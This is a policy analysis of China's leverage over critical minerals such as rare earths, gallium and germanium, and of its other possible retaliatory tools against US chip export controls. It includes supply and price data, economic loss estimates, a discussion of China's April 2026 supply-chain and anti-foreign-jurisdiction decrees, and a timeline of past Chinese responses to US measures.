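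China's position in rare earths strengthens at each step from mine to magnet. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025 and is a net exporter of concentrate, the partly processed ore, but it still imported about two-thirds of the refined compounds and metals it used. It relies entirely on imports for heavy rare earths, according to Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*. Shipping records for 2021–2024 show that all American imports of terbium and lutetium compounds and metals came from China. In 2025 the country imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare earths as compounds and metals, plus whatever was inside finished goods.

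### Which parts of the chip industry depend on them

AI processors are mostly silicon, so a cut in mineral supplies would affect the chip industry mainly through its machines, its materials and the equipment around the processors. Chipmakers use sputtering targets that contain rare earths, and chipmaking machines need precise motors with strong rare-earth magnets. Data centres also use rare-earth magnets, according to the IEA.

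Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that switch faster or handle higher voltages than silicon. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, a USGS study by Nassar and colleagues (2024), lists the main uses of these semiconductors as radio amplifiers, power converters, lasers and LEDs. Schnebele found that integrated circuits accounted for 73% of American gallium consumption in 2025, and that many defence applications had no effective substitute.

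The largest American use of germanium is in optical fibre, which carries data within and between networks. Chipmakers also use germane gas, a germanium compound, in some processes. Antimony and natural graphite have little to do with chips. American companies use antimony mostly in flame retardants, lead alloys and ammunition, and graphite in batteries, steelmaking and brake linings. If China withheld these two in response to a chip rule, it would mainly hurt industries other than chipmaking.

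### What the controls did in 2025

The April controls quickly caused shortages. Exports of the seven elements and of magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May, and the IEA found that some carmakers had to slow production or stop temporarily. Exports recovered over the following months as China granted licences. The IEA's account is more plausible than the Council on Foreign Relations speaker's claim that car production almost halved, because many other companies in the sector were struggling but still producing.

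The longer-lasting effect was that foreign manufacturers paid much more than Chinese ones, even when they could obtain supplies. According to the IEA's July 2026 outlook, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much.

Chinese controls affected other minerals very differently. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for antimony in 2024. It banned sales of all three to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025, but only tightened checks on graphite.

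| Mineral | Trade, 2024 to 2025 | Average price, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | US imports rose from 11,000 to 25,000 kg | $439 to $580 per kg |
| Germanium metal | US imports fell from 21,000 to 7,000 kg | $1,991 to $4,100 per kg |
| Antimony | US imports of oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes | $10.24 to $25 per pound |
| Natural graphite | Chinese exports in January–September rose from 109,000 to 115,000 tonnes | $1,050 to $1,000 per tonne (flake, US imports) |

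American imports of gallium more than doubled in 2025, even though China banned gallium sales to the United States for over ten months of that year. Schnebele does not explain the increase. Primary producers outside China made only about 9,000 kg in 2025, much less than the United States imported, so a good part of the metal must have come from existing stocks, recycled scrap or Chinese gallium that passed through third countries. Some may also have come directly from China after it lifted the ban in November. Antimony imports are easier to explain without shipments of Chinese metal through third countries, because Russia and Tajikistan together mine more antimony than China does, though some Chinese antimony may have arrived that way too.

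China's germanium exports in the first nine months of the year fell from 36,656 kg in 2023 to 18,787 kg in 2024 and 7,520 kg in 2025. Because China sold less to everyone, third countries had less to resell, and American imports dropped by two-thirds. If China bans sales to only one country, that country can still get the minerals through neighbours and allies that are able to buy them. To prevent this, China has to cut supplies to countries it has no quarrel with or track the goods after they leave China, as the October 2025 rules would do.

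### The state of deliveries in 2026

China exported a record amount of rare-earth magnets in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that China was limiting the flow to the United States and had restricted sales to Japan since January. In August, the last full month before the Washington summit, China shipped 512 tonnes to the United States, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Monthly shipments vary too much for a single month to show intent, though the timing looks deliberate.

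The figures for Japan are better evidence of the effects of selective restriction. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use goods bound for Japan. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that magnet shipments to Japan fell 52% year on year in July and 17% in August. In August, exports of rare-earth compounds fell 48%, and exports of unwrought tungsten, a hard metal used in cutting tools and weapons, fell almost 95%. China restricted supplies to this large industrial economy while selling record quantities of magnets worldwide.

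Customs officials count rare-earth ores and metals separately from magnets. Exports of these ores and metals fell 6.4% by volume in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but their value rose 61% to $308 million, according to ANI's *China's Rare Earth Exports Surge 61% in Value Despite Volume Drop* (2026). The average value per tonne therefore rose by about 72%, because of higher prices, a more expensive mix of products, or both. By October the decline in volume had reached 8.7%, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime) reported in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Because these exports earn so little, China would lose little revenue by withholding them, although lost magnet sales would cost it more.

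### Estimates of the economic loss

Published estimates range from a few billion dollars to several trillion, mainly because they cover different minerals and measure different things.

Nassar and colleagues estimated the effect on US gross domestic product (GDP) if China stopped all its net exports of gallium and germanium:

| Mineral withheld | Central estimate of lost US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
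| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The calculation has two steps. The researchers first work out how much of the mineral American industry could still obtain, and at what price. They start with the lost Chinese exports, subtract any stocks that companies or governments could release and any spare capacity elsewhere, and then estimate how buyers and sellers would respond to higher prices.

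Next they use a table of what American industries buy from one another, divided into 405 groups, to see how the shortage would spread. The model assumes that everyone tries to stay as close as possible to their earlier pattern of business. In mathematical terms, it minimises

Σ(z′ − z)² + Σ(y′ − y)² + Σ(v′ − v)²

where z is what industries buy from each other, y is what final customers buy, v is the value each industry adds, and the marks indicate the amounts after the disruption. One constraint is that industries cannot use more of the mineral than is available:

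Σ m·x′ ≤ M′

Here x′ is an industry's new output, m is the amount of the mineral it needs per unit of output, and M′ is the total supply left. The researchers also adjust for the possibility that much of an industry's output contains no gallium. If only a tenth of an industry's output uses gallium, the model stops counting the industry's demand for it once output has fallen by a tenth. Without this adjustment, the model would treat every chip as though it contained gallium and greatly exaggerate the loss.

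A loss of $3.4 billion is only about 0.01% of US GDP, but it is more than 200 times the value of the gallium metal the United States imported in 2025, which was roughly $15 million. Most of the loss comes from reduced chip production rather than from the higher price of the metal, according to Metal Tech News (2024).

The model's price forecasts have been less accurate. It predicted that a total ban would raise germanium prices by 26% and gallium prices by more than 150%. The price of germanium more than doubled in 2025 even though China was still exporting some of it, so either the model underestimated the shortage or other demand also pushed up the price. American import prices for gallium rose by about 30%, but that year's ban applied only to the United States, a smaller shock than the one in the model.

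The IEA's estimate for rare earths is far larger. If China fully implemented its controls, including those of October 2025, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk. Carmaking accounts for over $3 trillion of that, and the United States and Europe could each face direct losses of over $1.5 trillion. For battery-grade graphite, the IEA estimates that a complete halt in trade would put more than $300 billion of production a year at risk.

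These figures are best read as upper limits. They measure the value of goods whose production depends on the minerals, whereas the USGS study estimates how much the whole economy would shrink after companies had adjusted. The IEA's figure also depends on a severe and lasting cut-off, but in 2025 China began granting licences again within months. But the agency is right that the value of the minerals is a poor guide to the damage. It calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Carmakers could easily absorb that increase, but they couldn't sell cars if a shortage of rare earths left them without motors.

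### How long the leverage will last

China's hold on rare earths will probably last well into the 2030s, because new capacity elsewhere is concentrated in mining, where China's share is lowest. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by 50% by 2035. Existing operations and their planned expansions would meet about half of that demand in mining, a quarter in refining and well under a fifth in magnets. Announced new projects would narrow the gap but not close it. If all of them succeed, countries outside China could mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refine less than 40,000 tonnes and process about 18,000 tonnes into metal, alloys and magnets.

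The US government is paying to speed this up. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets, compared with an average market price of $69 for the oxide in 2025. The department agreed to buy everything MP's planned second magnet factory makes for a decade, and lent the company $150 million for a plant to separate heavy rare earths. As of October 2025, according to CSIS, another company, Noveon Magnetics, was the only maker of rare-earth magnets in the United States.

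American production of rare-earth compounds and metals roughly doubled in 2025, to 8,900 tonnes. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes a modest decline in the concentration of refining since 2023 to new US projects and higher Malaysian output. Production of heavy rare earths is further behind. At least five American companies were developing commercial-scale plants in 2025, but Johnston found that none had sustained production at that scale. An Australian producer plans a separation plant in Malaysia, and a US government lender has approved $465 million to expand a mine in Brazil that is rich in terbium and dysprosium.

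Money will not remove every obstacle to replacing Chinese supply. Refineries outside the dominant producing country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers. China has banned exports of its rare-earth processing technology since 2023. Buyers can also reduce their needs, but slowly. After an earlier round of Chinese controls, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's rare-earth use to 30% below its 2010 level.

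Other countries could probably break China's gallium monopoly sooner than its other mineral monopolies, although it looks like the strongest. Producers outside China have an estimated 120,000 kg of annual capacity, most of it idle, and the United States uses only about 19,000 kg a year. Restarting a fifth of the idle plants could in principle supply the whole American market. Nassar and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how soon these plants could reopen, and those in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing between 2013 and 2016. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the Pentagon has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

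Companies are already developing new sources of antimony. One began mining in Montana in 2025, and another started building a mine in Idaho that October with a conditional Pentagon award of $80 million. Graphite mining is growing outside China too. Tanzania more than doubled its output to 75,000 tonnes in 2025, and a proposed mine in Alaska would produce 175,000 tonnes of concentrate a year, over twice what the United States now consumes. But Chinese companies own some of the new capacity abroad, including graphite mines in Tanzania and Mozambique and a processing plant in Indonesia, so moving production out of China doesn't always end dependence on China.

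Stockpiles could help much sooner than new factories. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could store a year's worth of the magnet rare earths they import from China, in forms from oxides to finished magnets, for about $200 million a year in net operating costs. For 11 high-risk materials, the cost would be under $900 million a year. Washington announced a national stockpile, Project Vault, in early 2026, according to USGS (2026). Filling it will be harder than paying for it, because China can refuse to license exports meant for storage and supplies from elsewhere are already scarce.

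## What could China do besides withholding minerals?

China can blacklist American companies, investigate them, turn away their products or hold back finished parts that foreign factories need. It can impose many of these measures in a day and aim them at a single company, but most would do less damage than a shortage of magnets. The main exception is withholding finished parts, which disrupted carmaking in October 2025. In spring 2026 China also issued rules for punishing companies that obey foreign restrictions, and these are the most directly relevant to a new US chip rule.

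### Blacklists

The unreliable entity list dates from 2020. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就调整不可靠实体清单措施答记者问* (2026) cites the list's own rules and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 as the legal basis for the April 2025 listings. The export-control list is narrower because it blocks only dual-use exports, so a company on it can still sell in China. The ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就调整出口管制管控名单措施答记者问* (2026) cites China's export-control legislation as the legal basis for that list.

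China can put a company on its unreliable entity list for cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. The ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, in September 2024 over its treatment of products from Xinjiang, and listed it in February 2025, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. The ministry also listed Illumina, an American maker of gene sequencers, and the law firm Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) suggests that the company's lobbying for restrictions may have been the reason.

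A company on the list loses only the business it does with China. A defence contractor that sells nothing there may lose access to some Chinese parts, but a chipmaker could lose one of its largest markets. Debevoise found that China had used the list and the sanctions law relatively rarely. One reason may be that they also hurt Chinese customers and suppliers.

In August 2026 Beijing used a third list, the countermeasure list, which bars everyone in China from any dealings with the organisations on it. The ministry added seven American organisations, none of them chipmakers, a few days after the last of the US measures it was answering. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that one of them, Compliance Testing, had assisted the Federal Communications Commission and that the other six had supported US sanctions over Xinjiang. The six include Altana Technologies, whose software helps companies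 screen their supply chains for forced labour, and Applied DNA Sciences, which traces cotton, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

The package that included the drone controls Gupta noted also stopped US-based certification bodies from conducting follow-up factory inspections under China's compulsory product-certification system. The ministry called its measures restrained and threatened more if Washington introduced further restrictions.

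China has also sanctioned companies from US allies, including five US-linked units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that the ministry suspended those sanctions for another two months in November.

### Investigations of American companies

China has used competition law and security law against American chip companies. After a security review in 2023, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from Micron. In September 2025 the competition regulator found that Nvidia had broken the Anti-Monopoly Law in a case over its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli network-equipment company. The following month the regulator began investigating Qualcomm over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip company.

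An investigation can put pressure on a company long before any penalty, because managers and investors don't know how it will end. It does China little harm unless it leads to a ban on products that Chinese companies need. But the White House says the truce ended such investigations, so a new case against a chipmaker would look like a breach.

In August 2026 China opened its first national security investigation in foreign trade, into imported office printers and copiers that use foreign software. Global Times' *China launches first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026) cites the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. Chinese officials defined foreign software as software that any foreign person or company develops, tests or maintains, so a ban could affect Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones.

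It would also be expensive for Chinese offices. Imports make up about half of the Chinese market, and domestic producers that own all their technology have less than a quarter, according to Xinhua's *Experts say China's first national security investigation in foreign trade marks governance* (2026). Even if those producers doubled their output, they could not replace all the imports.

### Turning away American chips and software

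Since late 2025 China has ordered state-funded data centres to replace foreign AI chips and banned Chinese companies from using certain US and Israeli cybersecurity software, according to a Reuters report that Inside Retail carried in spring 2026. China has also told chipmakers that at least half of the equipment they use to add capacity must be Chinese. The rule still allows some foreign equipment, probably because China cannot yet make the most advanced machines itself.

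Beijing held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 more informally, first through guidance to buyers and then at customs. Stan cites a US trade official who said in July that very few of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong, although Washington's licences would have allowed about 750,000.

This reduces Nvidia's sales and Chinese AI developers' computing power, while Chinese chipmakers gain customers. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 discussion, one contributor thought China was pressuring Nvidia to gain leverage over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who seemed to have considerable influence with Trump.

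Refusing to buy American chips is a poor response to a US ban on selling them, because both governments would be blocking the same sales. Beijing could refuse the chips Washington still allows, but it has already refused most of them. It has more room to retaliate in other markets where American companies still have Chinese customers, such as older chips, chipmaking machines and business software. China's review of Palo Alto Networks, which Gupta counted among Beijing's August countermeasures, was a step toward this kind of retaliation.

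### The supply-chain rules of April 2026

China's State Council, or cabinet, published two sets of rules in April 2026. The first, Decree 834, deals with threats to China's supply chains. Much of it concerns domestic planning, such as stockpiles and a list of critical sectors, which the government had not yet published when the law firm CMS wrote *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*. Four articles matter for retaliation:

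- Article 13 lets officials act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information in China in breach of Chinese law. Debevoise expects it to cover unapproved forced-labour audits but probably not ordinary checks on a business partner.
- Article 14 covers foreign governments that discriminate against China. After an investigation, China can restrict trade with them or charge special fees.
- Article 15 covers foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese partners or discriminate against them. China can bar them from trade, investment and dealings with Chinese companies, and can extend the penalties to businesses they control.
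- Article 16 obliges everyone in China to carry out these penalties. Debevoise warns that individuals who don't comply could be stopped from leaving the country.

In June, China's Ministry of Commerce set out its procedure for investigating supply chain security in *商务部公告2026年第24号 公布《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》* (2026). The ministry can open a case itself, and Chinese companies can send it evidence. It may question witnesses, hold hearings and inspect sites abroad unless the other country objects. If a company does not cooperate, the ministry can decide the case using the information it has. The procedure sets no deadline for a decision, so a case could last for weeks or years.

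The ministry can suspend a case whenever it considers this necessary, and can end it if the foreign side withdraws the measure or reaches a settlement. China could therefore open a case after a new US rule, offer to drop it in exchange for a concession, and impose a penalty only if the talks failed.

A chip company that obeys US law could easily fall under Article 15. *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026), by the law firm Akin, gives the example of a company that stops selling to a Chinese customer because of the US Entity List. The customer could ask the ministry to investigate, but the company would risk heavy fines or criminal charges in the United States if it kept selling. In the Reuters report, Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, complained that China can buy less from foreign firms with little consequence,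 while a foreign firm that reduces its dependence on China risks an investigation.

### The rules against foreign jurisdiction

The second set of rules, Decree 835, targets laws that one country applies to conduct in another. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction". They used that phrase for the US rule of 16 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

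Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company stops renting computing power to a Chinese AI developer because a US rule requires it to. China could respond in several steps:

1. The Justice Ministry decides, with other departments, whether the US rule is improper (Article 6). It considers international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the United States, the harm to China and any "other factors" it thinks relevant.
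2. Once it announces that the rule is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. Debevoise reads the wording as excluding foreign companies, though their Chinese subsidiaries could apply.
3. The AI developer can sue the Malaysian company in a Chinese court for damages (Article 14). Squire Patton Boggs thinks this applies even to companies with no operations in China.
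4. The Justice Ministry can order the company not to comply with the US rule (Article 13). If it disobeys, it can face fines and lose access to Chinese trade, public contracts and data (Article 17).
5. Officials can put the company on a new Malicious Entity List (Article 8), which allows them to freeze its assets, refuse visas to its staff and ban transactions with it. They can also list anyone who promotes such foreign measures, which Debevoise thinks could include lobbyists.

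Article 7 separately allows measures against the foreign state itself, including restrictions on trade and investment. Under Article 9, a company that changes its conduct can ask officials to suspend or lift its penalties. Article 11 lets others ask permission to deal with a penalized company.

It is less clear that China would use Decree 835 against a chip rule. In their guide for the law firm Han Kun, Zheng, Ying and colleagues point out that Article 19 gives priority to more specific laws in some fields, including export controls. They conclude that the Commerce Ministry's 2021 Blocking Rules still take priority when a foreign government restricts Chinese companies' business with third countries, as a US rule on Malaysian data centres would. However, if Washington brings back the affiliates rule, Squire Patton Boggs considers it an obvious candidate for the new procedure.

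China would probably begin with the older rules, because it has already used them. The ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, in response to US sanctions on Chinese oil refineries. Whichever rules China chose, much of the burden would fall on companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because those companies would have to break either Chinese or American law. Their governments might lobby Washington in response, but the companies could also stop selling to Chinese customers.

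The new rules are harder to suspend than a blacklist because they allow private lawsuits. A ministry can lift its own measures as part of a deal, but a Chinese company that has won damages will want to keep the money. Zhong Lun cites a recent case in Nanjing in which a Chinese company recovered over 80 million yuan (roughly $11 million) from a foreign partner that had stopped payments because of another country's sanctions.

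### Withholding finished parts and solar equipment

A shortage of cheap parts can do a lot of damage, as happened with Nexperia. The Dutch company makes simple chips for cars and other products. It manufactures many of them in Europe but sends most to China for packaging and testing. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, was already on the US Entity List, so the affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

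The day after Washington issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about the company's management. In early October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. The chips often cost only a few cents, but manufacturers cannot replace them quickly because they must first test and approve any substitute.

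The dispute eased after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Lee and Goldberg (2025) reported in *Letter from Washington* that the United States appeared to have relaxed its restrictions on Wingtech, while China agreed to allow exports for civilian use. Beijing announced on 9 November that it was lifting the relevant controls.

China could impose a ban like the one on Nexperia wherever foreign companies rely on Chinese factories for the last stage of production. Such a ban works within weeks, and officials can withdraw it just as fast, but it gives customers a strong reason to move that stage out of China. It is also hard to aim at the United States alone. China imposed the Nexperia ban in response to a Dutch decision, but it hurt carmakers on three continents.

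Solar equipment would be a narrower target. Chinese officials have held early talks with manufacturers about limiting exports of their most advanced solar technology to the United States, according to the Reuters report. Limits would mostly hurt American companies that want to build solar-panel factories, though Chinese equipment makers would also lose sales. Joe Mazur of Trivium China told Reuters that officials would keep looking for new choke points and "throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". Limiting solar equipment would do almost nothing to the American chip industry. Its value in a chip dispute would be to give Washington another problem to negotiate over.

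### Slowing purchases

China can buy fewer American soybeans and aircraft without passing a law, because state companies do much of the buying. From late May 2025, it stopped buying US soybeans and turned to Brazil and Argentina. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion said China was withholding purchases of soybeans and Boeing jets as leverage and had explicitly tied them to tariffs.

The truce set a schedule for those purchases, which Beijing can slow down. According to the American account, which Lee and Goldberg summarise, China promised to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. That is at least 87 million tonnes in total, over a period long enough for several disputes. Lee and Goldberg doubted that China would meet the first target, because it had already covered its needs for 2026 and had little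 storage left. Since a missed target can have an ordinary commercial explanation, China could easily deny that slow buying was retaliation.

American farmers bear most of the cost, and China pays relatively little as long as South American harvests are good. Boeing is a riskier target for Beijing because Chinese airlines want its aircraft and depend on American spare parts. US officials told Reuters that jet-engine makers, in turn, need Chinese yttrium, so each side can delay the other's part of a deal. China went ahead with a Boeing order in November 2026, so it can also delay deliveries or later orders.

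China could also raise tariffs, which would affect a wider range of American exporters. It has suspended an additional 24% tariff on US goods until 10 January but still charges 10%. Its tariff commission said in November that it would adjust its countermeasures depending on what Washington did, though it was referring to new US tariffs rather than chip restrictions.

### Speed, reversibility and cost

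| Measure | How fast it works | How easily China can reverse it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Same day, or months if China investigates first | Easily, by suspending the listing | Listed companies and their Chinese partners |
| Antitrust and security investigations | Immediate uncertainty, but months or more to a penalty | Easily before a final decision | The company, and Chinese buyers if a ban follows |
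| Refusing US chips and software | Days at customs, longer to replace installed products | Easily for new orders, less so after customers switch | US suppliers and Chinese users |
| Decrees 834 and 835 | Unclear, with no deadline for investigations | Easily for official penalties, less so for court awards | Multinationals, including those in third countries |
| Withholding finished parts | Weeks | Easily, though customers may leave for good | Foreign manufacturers and Chinese factories |
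| Limits on solar equipment | Probably months, as factories are planned far ahead | Easily | US solar manufacturers and Chinese equipment makers |
| Slowing purchases | Weeks, depending on the harvest or delivery schedule | Easily, but farmers cannot recover a lost season | US farmers and Boeing |

Blacklisting is probably the easiest first response to a chip rule, because China can choose a target of the right size and suspend the measure later. Withholding finished parts would put more pressure on Washington but would also hurt countries whose cooperation Beijing wants. Refusing more chips would hurt Chinese AI developers when a US rule had just reduced their other sources of computing power.

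Gupta discussed the drone controls and the Palo Alto Networks review, but no other analyst who commented around the Washington summit discussed any of these measures. None of the analysts presented blacklists, new antitrust cases, finished parts, the April rules or slower soybean and Boeing purchases as a likely response to a chip restriction.

Earlier commentary had discussed some of these options. Terzer mentioned the first use of the blocking rules in May, and law firms had been advising clients on both decrees since April. The September analysts' focus on rare earths is reasonable for judging the worst that China could do, but less helpful for predicting its first response. Beijing had answered the summer's US restrictions with blacklists, reviews and selective export controls, and had kept its rare-earth rules suspended.

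## How did China answer earlier US restrictions?

China responded to most US chip restrictions between October 2022 and summer 2026 with only a protest, or with no action that outsiders have linked to them. Three times, it announced new controls on mineral exports within ten days of a US rule. The third and largest package, in October 2025, led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule. China retaliated again on a smaller scale in June and August 2026, but in response to a Pentagon blacklist, import bans and forced-labour listings rather than chip restrictions.

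### The record since October 2022

Washington took at least eleven steps in this period to limit China's access to advanced chips or the means of making them. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and a chronology by the news agency AFP, carried by Channels TV (2025), cover the earlier ones.

| US measure | China's response | Days between | Did China link them publicly? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
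| 7 October 2022: licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Protest, then a complaint at the World Trade Organization, 12 December | 66 to the complaint | Yes | US rules remain, in tighter form |
| December 2022: 36 companies blacklisted | None clearly tied to it | – | – | No deal followed |
| 17 October 2023: limits extended to less powerful chips | Export licences for graphite, 20 October | 3 | No | Both sides kept their controls |
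| 2 December 2024: wider limits on chips and chipmaking machines | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 3 December | 1 | Implied, as the ban applied only to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025; the US rules stayed |
| January 2025: licensing of AI chips for most of the world | None clearly tied to it | – | – | Washington later dropped the worldwide rule |
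| April 2025: licences for Nvidia's H20 | None separable from the tariff dispute | – | – | Washington agreed in July to allow sales |
| May 2025: warning against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere | Slower rare-earth licences, possibly for this reason | Unclear | No | Talks in June restored some supplies |
| Late May 2025: limits on chip-design software | None separate | – | – | Washington lifted the limits after talks |
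| 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | Controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, 9 October | 10 | Yes, among other reasons | Each side suspended its measure |
| April 2026: halt to some machine sales to the chipmaker Hua Hong | None clearly tied to it | – | – | No known change |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Protest, 4 June | 4 | Yes | Guidance stands |

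Broader US restrictions have not always drawn stronger Chinese responses. The rules of October 2022 were probably the broadest on the list, yet China imposed no countermeasure. It accused Washington of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", and on 12 December it opened a dispute over the controls at the World Trade Organization. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the Biden administration's controls blocked sales of the most advanced chips, then of the machines and software for making them, and finally of the components China would need to build such machines itself.

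Beijing may have replied mildly in part because it had few tools ready. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), until 2023 China mostly punished trading partners by quietly refusing their goods, such as Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Australian barley and wine in 2021. It used export controls largely for weapons and related technology. A 2020 law allowed countermeasures against any country that abused export controls, but the government was still drawing up the lists and procedures it needed to apply the law to minerals.

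China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in summer 2023. This came about nine months after the October 2022 US chip rules and within days of new Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines, so it is unclear which restriction China was answering, if either. The Carnegie Endowment found that the early licensing rules did not stop exports. Officials used them to learn where the minerals went and how industries abroad coped. Graphite followed in October 2023, three days after the second round of US chip rules. Graphite is a battery material with little connection to chips, and China did not present the licensing as a response to those rules.

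December 2024 is a much clearer case. New Chinese regulations on dual-use goods took effect on 1 December, Washington issued its chip rules on the 2nd, and China announced its first outright ban on mineral exports to the United States on the 3rd. GZERO Media, in *Biden tightens China's access to chips one last time*, took this as a sign that Beijing was ready to take a hard line with the incoming Trump administration. The Carnegie Endowment thought the immediate effects were modest because companies had already built up stocks in response to the 2023 licensing rules. The Biden administration did not withdraw its rules.

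Tariffs make it harder to tell which Chinese measures in spring 2025 were responses to US chip restrictions. China imposed rare-earth controls in April, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, according to a New York Times article in Business Standard. The US limits on Nvidia's H20 chip came later that month, while both governments were raising tariffs on each other, and no Chinese measure stands out as a response to them. Washington reversed the limits on its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company said the White House had assured it that it would get licences. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributed the reversal partly to Trump's taste for deals, since his administration described it as a bargaining chip.

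The warning about Huawei's chips may have had a larger effect. The Commerce Department issued it the day after the Geneva talks of May 2025 produced a tentative truce. According to *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*, a New York Times article, the warning angered China and led it to restrict rare earths again. Geopolitechs describes a similar account as reported by the media but unverified. The link is hard to check because China can slow licensing without announcing it. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the delays after Geneva but doesn't tie them to the chip warning.

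Washington then retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials to push China back into talks. According to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report, none of these restrictions seemed meant to last, and the episode led Washington to accept a link between export controls and trade negotiations, which Beijing had long wanted.

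### The affiliates rule and the weeks before Busan

By late September 2025 Beijing thought it had a truce with Washington, after four rounds of talks, the latest in Madrid, and a phone call between Xi and Trump on 19 September. The US affiliates rule of 29 September therefore came as a surprise, according to Chinese analysts cited in The New York Times' *With Tariff Threat and Trade Controls, China and U.S. Renew Game*. Four days before the rule, however, China had itself placed six more American companies on its control lists, three of them for doing business with Taiwan's military, according to a contributor to a ChinaFile discussion.

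China's Commerce Ministry condemned the rule about an hour after it appeared, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"*. The newsletter raised the possibility that different American agencies were pursuing conflicting aims. Brookings estimated that the rule covered more than 3,000 subsidiaries, while The Wire China (2025) put the number of additional companies at more than 20,000.

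Other American actions annoyed Beijing around the same time. On 29 September the US Senate voted to limit American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing, and to stop American biotechnology companies buying from certain Chinese suppliers. On 3 October Washington published details of its port fees on Chinese ships. *Escalating US-China rare earth tensions signal determination to decouple* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, suggests that Taiwan may also have been part of Beijing's motive. The US commerce secretary had proposed on 30 September that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and Beijing may have worried about Taiwanese chip technology moving to the United States.

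China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October, according to Caixin (2025). This was only five days after the affiliates rule, but the Dutch government had also taken control of the company by then, so China had two reasons to act. The rare-earth rules followed on 9 October.

Chinese officials gave two explanations for the 2025 export controls on rare earths and battery materials. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman said the rules responded both to the diversion of Chinese minerals to military users and to the US expansion of export controls on 29 September. But in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, published a few days later, China's Ministry of Commerce called the rules "normal actions" to improve its control system. The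 ministry also complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, in the 20 days since the Madrid talks.

The second explanation is hard to accept as stated. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, openly treated the rules as a response to the US action of 29 September, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The ministry probably wanted to present the rules as a security regulation, which is easier to defend to Japan and Europe than a reprisal against the United States, while letting officials in Washington infer from the date that the rules were retaliation.

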